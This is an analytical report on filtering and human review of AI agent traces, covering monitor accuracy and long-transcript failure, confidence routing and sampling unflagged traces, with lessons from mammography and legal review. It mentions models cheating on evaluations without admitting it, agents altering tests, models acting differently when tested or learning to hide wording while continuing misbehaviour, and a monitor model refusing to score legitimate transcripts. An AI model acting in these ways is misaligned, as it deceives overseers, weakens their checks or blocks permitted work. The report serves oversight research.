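The simplest filter is a keyword rule, which flags any trace containing a listed word or pattern. It has the same weakness as the word search for refusals described earlier, but it takes very little compute, so it is most useful as a first pass over a huge collection. While investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. If each flagged transcript were as long as the 27,000-token trace, people would need 13 million hours to read them all.

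A language model that reads the whole trace is less tied to particular words, but it depends heavily on its instructions. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had nine models judge whether an assistant serving many customers had leaked one customer's data to another. In the most obvious cases, the assistant answered with the wrong kind of information, such as a blood group instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every such leak with no false alarms. The models averaged 60.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the answer was the right kind of information, and the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. A team whose filter performs poorly should therefore try telling it exactly what to check before paying for a stronger model.

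Some faults are beyond any filter that reads one trace at a time. Xu's percentages are balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's recall and the share of sound traces it passes. For the filter in the worked case, that is 94%. The highest possible value is

**best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV**

The total variation distance (TV) measures how differently faulty and sound traces read. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. A filter's balanced accuracy is ½ plus half the difference between the share of sound traces it passes and the share of faulty traces it passes. TV is the largest that difference can be, so balanced accuracy cannot exceed ½ + TV/2. If a leaked address looks just like the customer's own, TV is 0 and even a perfect reader can only guess.

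More evidence can solve this problem. Xu ran the same request again with the other customer's data changed, so that a leak would change the answer. The nine models averaged 90.0% when they saw both runs and had a rule for comparing them, but 50.4% when Xu asked them only to imagine the second run.

A team can also run several filters and send people the traces on which the filters disagree. This works only if the filters make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 3,957 questions relevant to oversight, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. The errors of two models, from Anthropic and Google, had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model.

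Suppose two filters each miss 10 of 100 faults. If their misses were independent, about one fault would get past both. With a correlation of 0.60, about six would, and looking for disagreements between the filters would not reveal them. A human reader therefore adds more to a model's judgement than a second model does, at least on questions like these.

Finally, a filter can use a model's confidence. The simplest way to measure this is to ask the model how sure it is. Another is to have it answer many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Asking an agent to report its own misconduct is less promising. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked and described it as wrong less than half the time.

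### Sending people the cases where a model is unsure

Google DeepMind tested routing by confidence on a rating task (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, *Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). An AI rater searched the web and judged up to 50 times whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers was accurate. Its confidence in a sentence was the share of its judgements that agreed with the most common one. Sentences with confidence of 62% or lower went to people.

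| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with people on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences where it was unsure. The gain from routing is easy to calculate:

**gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − the model's accuracy on those items)**

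Here that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points. When people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict, combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the AI too much.

This early result was encouraging but limited. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so they may have slightly overestimated the gain. As raters gained experience, the evidence stopped making them more accurate, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

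Two follow-ups have been less successful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a wider range of questions, including long documents and deception. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items, and the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On a set of items where the model was least confident, people got 28.4% right without help and the model got 37.7%. By the formula above, sending those items to people would lower accuracy.

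Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Anthropic's model would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. But no routing method came close, although they tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever scored higher.

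The people in all three studies were online workers, so specialists might add more. But routing by confidence has another weakness for trace review when faults are rare. If one trace in 1,000 is faulty, a model that labels every trace sound is right 99.9% of the time, so high confidence is justified. People would then see the traces the model was unsure about and none of the faulty ones it passed with confidence. Low confidence can be a useful extra reason to flag a trace, but it is a poor substitute for flagging the traces the model rates as likely to be faulty.

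### When the filter and the reviewer miss the same faults

The share of faults that the whole process catches is

**share caught = recall × hit rate**

In the worked case, 90% × 70% gives 63%. This is exact if the hit rate refers to the faulty traces that the filter flags. If a team measures its reviewers separately, for example on planted faults in unfiltered traces, the answer depends on whether the filter and the reviewers miss the same ones. Suppose that the filter misses 10 of 100 faults and the reviewers would miss 30 if they saw them all:

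| Faults that the filter misses | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to what reviewers miss | 63 |
| All among the 30 that reviewers would miss | 70 |
| All among the 70 that reviewers would recognise | 60 |

If the filter and the reviewers find the same faults hard, together they catch more than the product of the filter's recall and the reviewers' hit rate predicts, because the reviewers would probably have missed the faults that the filter misses. But some faults then have almost no chance of being found. Teams can easily overlook these faults when they measure these rates, because they usually test with faults that somebody has already noticed or written on purpose.

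Suppose only half of the 100 real faults are like those in the test. The other half are subtler, with a recall of 30% and a hit rate of 20%. The process catches about 32 of the first 50 and 3 of the other 50, so the true share caught is 35%, but the estimate from the test would still be 63%.

A filter can also make its reviewers' mistakes more like its own. In one condition, Shi and colleagues showed raters three possible answers from a model, with reasons. On questions that Anthropic's model got wrong when working alone, these raters' majority answer was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. They also recognised 81.2% of unsafe agent plans, compared with 89.7% without help. The way raters were assigned to conditions doesn't prove that the help was responsible, but the pattern fits what Jain and colleagues found.

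Flagged traces often come with the filter's explanation of what looks wrong. The explanation can save time, but reviewers who read it first may accept a false alarm. They could record their own verdict before reading it, at least on a sample of traces. For a long trace, a compromise is to show reviewers where to look without saying what the filter concluded.

### How filters cope with longer traces

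The worked case assumes 90% recall at every trace length, but a filter can get worse as transcripts grow. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 look for subtly dangerous actions by coding agents. The models missed these actions 2 to 30 times as often when they came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as when they appeared on their own. A model whose miss rate rose thirtyfold must have missed no more than about 3% of the actions when they appeared on their own, so it would have looked excellent on short transcripts.

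A person would take about 42 hours to read a transcript of 800,000 tokens. Martin and Roger point out that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. Regular reminders of what to look for, placed throughout the transcript, partly solved the monitors' difficulty with long transcripts.

In the worked case, even the smallest of these effects, a doubling of the filter's misses, would lower recall from 90% to 80% and the number of faults recognised from 63 to 56. The queue would shrink by only ten traces.

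Long transcripts can also cause more false alarms. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models as monitors on transcripts of an agent that pays a user's debts by bank transfer. In some, the agent broke a rule, for example by paying the wrong person or splitting a forbidden payment into smaller ones. The monitor rated each transcript from 1 to 5 for suspiciousness. In transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave honest and dishonest runs almost the same average rating. When the scores are that close, any threshold low enough to catch most dishonest runs also sends many honest ones to reviewers.

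Yang and colleagues did better by dividing the work. One model listed the relevant facts, such as who was supposed to receive money and who did, and another judged only the list. For most kinds of violation, this restored a difference of more than 1.5 points. But the researchers wrote separate instructions for each kind, specifying which facts the first model should collect. The list can leave out the fact that matters, especially if nobody anticipated the fault.

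They also found a failure that had little to do with length. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge between 80% and 100% of the transcripts with split payments, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering. If the software treats a missing score as zero, reviewers won't see those transcripts, so it should flag them instead.

Some filters work about as well on long traces as on short ones. Xu repeated the test with two runs and a comparison rule on seven of the models, using agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points and were barely better than guessing by the end. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average declined smoothly, although no single model did. Nothing in the short sessions predicted which models would fail on long ones, so a team has to test its own filter on sessions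 as long as those it will handle in use.

Xu's test was unusually favourable to the models because they had an explicit rule and needed to compare only one stated value. Ordinary monitoring is closer to the test by Martin and Roger, in which filters had to search for an unknown fault.

### Finding the step where an error began

A filter saves more time if it also shows the reviewer where the fault is, but this is harder than flagging the trace. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models on judging each step of an agent's run. On the longest quarter of the runs, the models' accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower at judging individual steps and 11 to 22 points lower at finding the first error.

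Errors are often easiest to see in their consequences. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes how a checker reading a trace in order may accept the step that introduced an error, because it looks plausible, and flag only a later step. In the payroll task, a checker might accept the 19.5% tax rate and then flag a total that doesn't add up. A reviewer who starts at that total still has to work backwards to find the error.

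The failed search runs described earlier give a good idea of how well models do this. Liang and colleagues asked models to find the decisive error in each of the 1,243 runs. They told the models that the run had failed and what wrong answer it had given, so the models had less to work out than a filter does.

| Model | Single reading, exact step | SearchAuditor, exact step | SearchAuditor, close enough |
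|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 45% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32% | 40% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 36% | 48% |

SearchAuditor, the researchers' own method, has a model audit each run three times. One audit is a general reading. In another, the model starts from the conditions in the user's question, finds any that the agent never verified, and traces them back to an early decision. In the last, it goes through the run in order. The model then rereads the passages identified in the audits and decides between them.

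In a test on 300 runs, this method found the exact step 49% of the time. That fell to 44% when a majority vote replaced the last stage, and to 46% when all three audits were general readings. So checking the evidence seems to work better than counting votes when filters disagree.

A team could also find the weakest step in a solution with a process reward model, which is trained to score every step. But *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) notes that these models and similar error detectors are not designed to catch unsafe or deliberately manipulated reasoning.

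A filter that points reviewers to a passage could be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose reviewers spend five minutes on the indicated passage in each of the 2,088 flagged traces, and the filter points to the right place 59% of the time. They would need 174 hours and would recognise about 37 faults (90% × 59% × 70%), compared with 63 in 2,960 hours of full reading. They would therefore recognise ten times as many faults per hour. The 59% comes from search runs that were known to have failed, and the calculation assumes that a reviewer can recognise the fault from one passage, which would not be true of the payroll error.

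### Checking the traces that nobody flagged

A team that reads every flagged trace learns the filter's precision, but not its recall. If reviewers confirm 90 faults among the 2,088 flagged traces, they still can't tell from those traces whether the other 97,912 contain 10 faults, which would make recall 90%, or 810, which would make it 10%.

The remedy is an elusion test, a name that comes from document review in lawsuits. Reviewers read a random sample of the traces that the filter did not flag. The share that turn out to be faulty is the elusion rate, and multiplying it by the number of unflagged traces gives an estimate of the faults that escaped:

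**recall = faults among flagged traces ÷ (faults among flagged traces + elusion rate × unflagged traces)**

Estimating recall from a sample of unflagged traces works well when faults are fairly common. Suppose that 5% of the 100,000 traces are faulty, and that the filter flags 4,500 of the faulty traces and misses 500. Reviewers spend 850 hours reading 600 unflagged traces and find three faults. That suggests an elusion rate of 0.5%, or about 470 missed faults among the 93,600 unflagged traces. The estimated recall is then 91%, with a 95% interval from about 77% to 98%. If reviewers missed faults in the sample, the recall estimate would be too high.

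In the worked case, the test is much less informative. Only about one unflagged trace in 9,800 is faulty, so a sample of 300 will almost certainly be clean. By the rule of three, a clean sample of that size is still consistent with an elusion rate of 1%, or 979 missed faults, and a recall as low as 8%. To show that recall is at least 80%, reviewers would have to read about 12,000 traces without finding a fault, which would take 17,000 hours, even if they recognised every fault. If the true recall is 90%, a sample that large has a 73% chance of containing at least one of the ten missed faults, so it would probably fail the test.

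Reading more of the traces just below the threshold makes better use of the time. Under the bell-curve assumption, eight of the ten missed faults lie among the 8,000 traces with the next-highest scores. A random trace from that group is ten times as likely to be faulty as a random unflagged one. But a new kind of fault that the filter has no instructions for may score no higher than a sound trace, so reviewers still have to read some of the lowest-scoring traces.

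When real faults are rare, planting faults is a practical way to test a filter. A developer writes transcripts in which an agent misbehaves, runs them through the filter and counts how many it flags. With 100 such transcripts, the developer can estimate recall to within about six percentage points without anyone reading thousands of sound traces. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones. The test must also cover every stage of filtering, since a later filter can discard what an earlier one flagged. Public reports seldom give the share of known faults that reach a human reviewer, and GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes this about Anthropic and OpenAI.

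Evidence from outside the filter can help too. OpenAI says that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. GovAI, a research organisation, objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, because the monitor and the employees could then miss the same cases. Finding a fault that the filter missed is more informative. One of Anthropic's earlier scans overlooked a group of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and staff discovered them in August 2026 only because they were assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained an incident from January that Anthropic had not known about, so it then searched 481 million transcripts.

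### Recalibrating without losing faults

From reviewers' verdicts on flagged traces, staff can learn which alerts were false, but not which faults the filter missed. If staff use only those verdicts, they will tend to make the filter flag fewer traces. In the worked case, cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% triples precision and saves reviewers more than 2,000 hours, but the filter also misses another 12 faulty traces, which those verdicts would not reveal. Staff should therefore also use verdicts from the elusion sample and results on planted faults whenever they adjust the filter.

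Recalibrating the scores helps staff predict how many faults a queue will contain. After recalibration, about one in five traces with a score of 20% should be faulty. However, the usual methods keep the traces in the same order, so reviewers with time for the top 2,088 will read the same ones as before. Shi and colleagues saw a similar limit with confidence scores. Rescaling made the scores more accurate on average, but not necessarily better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

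Staff also need to repeat the tests when the model under review changes. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues studied safety classifiers that work from embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a model represents text. They shifted the embeddings by about one degree to imitate a model update. Before the shift, a classifier had an 85% chance of scoring a randomly chosen unsafe example above a safe one. Afterwards it had a 50% chance, the same as guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence. A filter that reads the text itself may be less fragile, but staff can still run it on a fixed set of known faults after every update without reading any traces, and this would reveal a drop that large.

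## What triage has achieved in mammography and document review

Breast screening programmes and law firms also let software influence what experts read. In both fields, researchers have later counted at least some of the missed cases, which developers can rarely do for traces.

### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support.

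*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI group in which a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The program also marked suspicious spots on the riskier scans, but radiologists were supposed to look at the scan before turning on the marks.

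| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 without AI support.

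The trial can't show how much of this came from the triage, because radiologists could also see the marks and the risk scores. Hernström and colleagues showed them the scores in the hope that they would look harder at scans where cancer was likely, to counteract the prevalence effect, and raise fewer false alarms on the rest. The program failed to score 0.7% of the examinations in the AI group, and the rule was to give unscored scans the standard double reading. A trace filter should similarly flag transcripts it fails to score.

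### Counting the cancers that screening missed

The last row of the table, the rate of interval cancers, comes closest to a count of misses. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI support if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%. The result just meets that standard, but it doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

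Gommers and colleagues also report that screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. These percentages are hard to compare because 420 cancers were diagnosed in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group, though random assignment should have given both about the same number. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed in the next two years. Some of the other 65 may be due to chance. Others may be slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have found, or that would never have harmed the woman. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

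Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of reading errors, because some grow only after the screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. At that rate, about 54 of MASAI's 175 interval cancers would have been visible to a radiologist at the time of screening, too few to compare the two groups precisely.

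### Triage in ordinary use

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each could choose whether to use the AI software. The software labelled more than half of the scans "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, its "safety net" alerted the radiologist only if they had already judged the scan clear.

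The safety net alert appeared for 2,233 scans in the AI group. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer, about an eighth of all the cancers found in that group. Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other alerts.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal and 30 seconds on scans without a label. In the AI group, they still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans that the software had labelled normal, or about one in 7,700. The quick readings may have missed others.

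After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 found without it. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Adjustment was needed because some radiologists read the scans labelled normal in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the harder ones. The adjustment seems reasonable, but much of the measured benefit depends on it.

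In both of these studies, at least one person read every scan. In a Spanish study, no radiologist read the low-risk scans. The study included 31,301 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But radiologists called back 14.8% more women, which exceeded the study's limit.

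### When the software is wrong

*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eyes of ten experienced readers from the British screening programme as they read mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results. The readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, judged them again with AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. On 14 healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

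The readers could inspect a marked spot and dismiss it, but they had nothing to check where there was no mark. Similarly, a reviewer who gets a 27,000-token trace with one passage highlighted can easily reject a false alarm in that passage, but may pay less attention to the rest of the trace.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

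These experiments probably exaggerate the effect in everyday screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were wrong, a far higher share than in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The MASAI results suggest that any harm from deference was smaller than the software's benefit, at least for that program and those radiologists.

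Screening researchers could measure this because a biopsy usually settles whether a woman has cancer, and cancer registries record cases diagnosed later. The researchers also agreed in advance how many extra missed cancers they would tolerate.

### Ranking documents by relevance

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other's requests, sometimes after searching millions of emails. Researchers writing a systematic review, which summarises all the studies on a question, may similarly have to screen thousands of abstracts to find a few dozen eligible studies.

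Both groups use software that learns from their decisions. A reviewer labels a few documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the program ranks the rest by predicted relevance. The reviewer reads from the top, and the program updates the ranking after each batch. Lawyers call this technology-assisted review. Unlike the trace filter in the previous section, it needs no fixed threshold, but somebody has to decide when to stop reading.

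Lawyers have good reason to measure how many relevant documents their searches miss. In 1985, Blair and Maron studied a keyword search of about 40,000 documents for a lawsuit over a rail accident. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Samples of the remaining documents showed that they had found about 20%.

Grossman and Cormack (2011) published the best-known comparison of technology-assisted review with exhaustive human reading. They used results from a public competition in which teams searched a large collection of company emails for documents relevant to invented lawsuits.

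| | Technology-assisted review | Exhaustive human review |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 77% | 59% |
| Precision | 85% | 32% |
| Share of documents that people read | 2% | 100% |

This result is impressive, but the comparison favoured the software. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the strongest teams, one of which was Cormack's own. Those teams could also consult the senior lawyer who decided what counted as relevant, whereas the human reviewers had only written guidelines. The result therefore shows what a well-run process can achieve, and a typical law firm may do worse.

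Reviewers also disagree about which documents are relevant. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) had two new teams review 5,000 documents from an earlier case. Each team selected only about half the documents the original lawyers had marked as relevant. Recall therefore has a clear meaning in a lawsuit only because one person or a court has the authority to decide what is relevant.

### When to stop reading

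The simplest stopping rule is to quit after a run of irrelevant documents, say 100 in a row, but it is unreliable. If one in 100 of the remaining documents is relevant, the next 100 will all be irrelevant 37% of the time.

Cormack and Grossman proposed a stricter rule in 2016. Reviewers first draw documents at random until they have found ten relevant ones. They then start again with the ranking and read until they have come across all ten. If the ranked reading had found a share r of all relevant documents, the chance that it would include all ten is

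**chance of finding all ten = r¹⁰**

At a recall of 74%, this chance is about 5%, so a team that follows the rule can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 74%. The team has to start by reading documents at random, and if 1% of them are relevant, it has to read about 1,000 to find ten.

Systematic reviewers often want to find 95% of the relevant studies, because one missing trial can change a medical conclusion. O'Mara-Eves and colleagues (2015) reviewed 44 papers on automated screening, most of which suggested that it could save 30% to 70% of the work, though sometimes it would miss about 5% of the relevant studies. But many such estimates assume that reviewers stop at exactly the right moment, which they can't recognise without knowing how many relevant studies remain. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) developed a statistical rule for deciding when reviewers can be confident of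 having reached 95%. It worked reliably but saved only 17% of the work on average, largely because reviewers had to keep screening to confirm that few relevant studies were left.

In lawsuits, disputes over how many documents to review are often about money. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a 2012 discrimination case with about three million emails, the defendant wanted to review only the 40,000 documents that software ranked highest, which would cost about $200,000. Judge Andrew Peck approved the use of the software but refused to fix that limit in advance. He argued that a reasonable stopping point depends on both the cost and what the unread documents seem to contain. The plaintiffs still objected that the agreed procedure set no standard for reliability.

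Neither field has a stopping rule that is both certain and easy to apply, but people in each know fairly well how much harm a miss does. Lawyers often accept a recall of around 75%, since many relevant emails repeat what others show and the opposing side can challenge a poor search. Reviewers in both fields can also estimate their misses later by checking a sample of what they rejected, as in an elusion test.

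### Screening with language models

A language model can judge each abstract from written instructions, without first learning from a reviewer's decisions. Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on published systematic reviews. With generic instructions, the model kept only 49% of the eligible studies. Detailed instructions based on each review's criteria raised this to 98%, and the model rejected 85% of the ineligible studies.

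The same group then built otto-SR, a system that automates most steps of a systematic review. It identified 96.7% of eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for the usual process with two human reviewers, and both rejected about the same number of ineligible studies. When it repeated 12 published reviews, it typically found about two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers seemed to have missed. Some of the model's apparent false alarms in such tests may therefore be human errors. However, the models may have seen the published reviews in training, which would make them look more accurate than they would be on a new question.

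A filter that rejects 85% of irrelevant material is useful for abstracts, which take a minute or less to read. With 100,000 traces of 27,000 tokens each, the same filter would leave almost 15,000 sound traces for people to read, which would take about 21,000 hours.

### What carries over to reasoning traces

The filter in the worked case sends about 2% of traces to people. That is close to the share of documents that people read in Grossman and Cormack's comparison, and far below the workload in any of the screening studies. Document review is therefore the closer precedent for leaving most of the material unread. Its basic method carries over well to traces. A team can rank them, read from the top and update the ranking as it learns, but measuring how well this works is much harder for traces than for documents.

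Part of the difficulty is that faults are less well defined than cancers. In the audit of 1,000 short traces described earlier, at least one of two trained reviewers failed 72 traces, but both failed only 38. Reviewers can answer a narrow question, such as whether an agent altered a test to make its code pass, far more consistently than the question of whether its reasoning was sound. AI help may also work better on narrow questions. Sánchez finds clear benefits when doctors use AI to look for one particular thing in an image. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in Sánchez's review, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez hypothesises that a doctor can quickly check a marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, a filter that points to a forbidden command will help a reviewer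 more than one that labels a plan deceptive.

Models also change faster than anyone can run a trial like MASAI, whose results on interval cancers appeared three years after the last woman joined. By then, a newer version of the program existed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two versions on Norwegian data. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but was no better on interval cancers. The researchers could test both versions on the same old scans because cancers had not changed. Old traces are less useful for testing a filter, because a new model may make different mistakes. A British screening trial of nearly 700,000 women will run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), and AI developers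 will probably have replaced their models several times before it ends.

Such a test also needs a large number of misses. MASAI's main result rests on 175 interval cancers. In the worked case, the filter and the reviewers together miss 37 faults per 100,000 traces. To accumulate 175 missed faults, a developer would need about 470,000 traces, and people would spend 14,000 hours reading the flagged ones. That assumes every missed fault later comes to light. If only one in ten does, the developer would need 4.7 million traces. The rule of first finding ten relevant items also requires many traces. At a fault rate of 0.1%, people would have to read about 10,000 random traces, which would take 14,000 hours, even if they recognised every fault.

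Many faults in an AI agent's work are never discovered. An undetected cancer usually grows until a doctor finds it, but a false statement in a report may never be noticed. Some faults have visible consequences, such as a program crash or a security alert at another company. Developers could link those events to the original traces, much as screening researchers link diagnoses in cancer registries to earlier mammograms. But those faults are probably not typical, and a record of them is especially unlikely to include an agent that hides its actions well.

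Someone also has to measure how often a triage model is wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez describes the eventual test, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model had missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors hadn't noticed because they saw one patient at a time. Trace reviewers who see only flagged traces are also poorly placed to notice such errors.

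Developers also have not agreed on how serious a miss is. A recall of 75% is tolerable when the missed items resemble the ones already found. It may be a poor standard for traces if the missed quarter includes the only one in which an agent copied a password. A team could set a different recall target for each kind of fault, but the most serious kinds are often the rarest, which makes it hardest to show that the team has met its targets for them.

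Finally, an AI model may adapt to having its traces read, whereas tumours do not respond to a radiologist's software and most emails in a lawsuit predate the search. A model can change its behaviour when it detects a test, and training can change what it writes, as Google's accidental penalty on written shortcuts did. Updating a document ranking with reviewers' verdicts is harmless because the documents stay the same. But if a developer uses verdicts on traces to train the model as well as the filter, the model may learn to avoid the wording that reviewers object to while continuing the behaviour. The filter would then flag fewer traces and reviewers would confirm fewer faults, just as they would if the model's behaviour had improved.

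## How to divide a fixed number of review hours

Suppose the team in the worked case has 1,000 hours, enough to read about 700 traces at 85 minutes each. The filter has flagged 2,088 of 100,000 traces, so most of the flagged traces will go unread. The team has to decide which ones to read and whether to read any of them twice.

### Three plans for 1,000 hours

The comparison assumes, as before, that the filter's scores for the sound traces and for the 100 faulty ones form two bell curves of the same width, with centres 3.3 standard deviations apart. It also assumes that reviewers recognise 70% of faults at each reading and that a second reader's misses are independent of the first's.

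| Plan | Faulty traces read | Faults recognised | What the team learns about other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 highest-scoring traces, once | 80 | 56 | Nothing about the 97,912 unflagged traces |
| 400 highest-scoring traces and 300 random unflagged ones, once | 73 | 51 | A loose upper limit on faults among the unflagged |
| 350 highest-scoring traces, twice | 71 | 65 | Nothing about the unflagged, but an estimate of the reviewers' hit rate |

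Reviewers find the most faults by reading fewer traces twice. The top 350 traces contain 71 faulty ones, and a first reading misses 21 of them. A second reader would recognise 15 of those 21. Spending the same hours on a single reading of the traces ranked 351 to 700 would find six, because that group contains only eight or nine faulty traces.

This advantage depends on the second reader noticing different faults from the first. If both readers find the same faults hard, the second may catch few of the 21. The plan still beats reading 700 traces once if the second reader catches a little over a quarter of what the first missed. The mammography experiment suggests this is possible, since all six radiologists later recognised nearly half of the cancers missed in ordinary work. But cancers were far more common in that later session, so a second reading in ordinary conditions might catch fewer.

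Reviewing the 300 random traces takes 425 hours, and the team learns very little from it. There is a 97% chance that the sample includes none of the ten missed faults. Even if reviewers find no faults in the sample, there could still be almost 1,000 missed faults, or 1,400 if reviewers recognise only 70% of faults.

The check is better at revealing a very bad filter. If the filter had missed 810 faults instead of ten, reviewers would have an 82% chance of recognising at least one in the sample. If it had missed 100, the chance would be only 19%. Random samples can also be combined across months. A team that read 300 traces a month for a year and found no faults could lower the upper limit to about 120 faults per 100,000 traces, provided that neither the model nor the filter changed. A smaller sample every month therefore seems more sensible than spending two-fifths of one month's hours on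 the check.

### When to leave a trace for the next one

During the Second World War, the American mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out how the US Navy should search for submarines. His theory also applies to a reader looking for a fault. Suppose that in each minute the reader has the same small chance, k, of noticing a fault that is present and still unnoticed. The chance that it remains unnoticed then shrinks by the same proportion every minute, so after t minutes

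**detection = 1 − e^(−kt)**

A 70% hit rate after 85 minutes gives a k of about 0.014 per minute.

| Time on a faulty trace | Chance of having noticed the fault |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 25% |
| 43 minutes | 45% |
| 85 minutes | 70% |
| 170 minutes | 91% |

The second 85 minutes add only 21 percentage points, compared with 70 for the first 85. Whether they are worthwhile depends on what else the reader could do with that time.

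A reader who has found nothing so far should become less suspicious of the trace. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is faulty (the chance that it is, divided by the chance that it isn't) fall by a factor of e^(−kt). The chance of finding a fault in the next minute is k times the current chance that the trace is faulty. The reader should therefore move on when that chance has fallen to the level of the best unread trace:

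**minutes before leaving = ln(odds for this trace ÷ odds for the next) ÷ k**

With 1,000 hours and the assumed scores, the cut-off is a 1.3% chance of a fault.

| Chance of a fault, from the filter's score | Minutes before leaving if nothing turns up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 303 |
| 10% | 148 |
| 4% | 79 |
| 2% | 29 |
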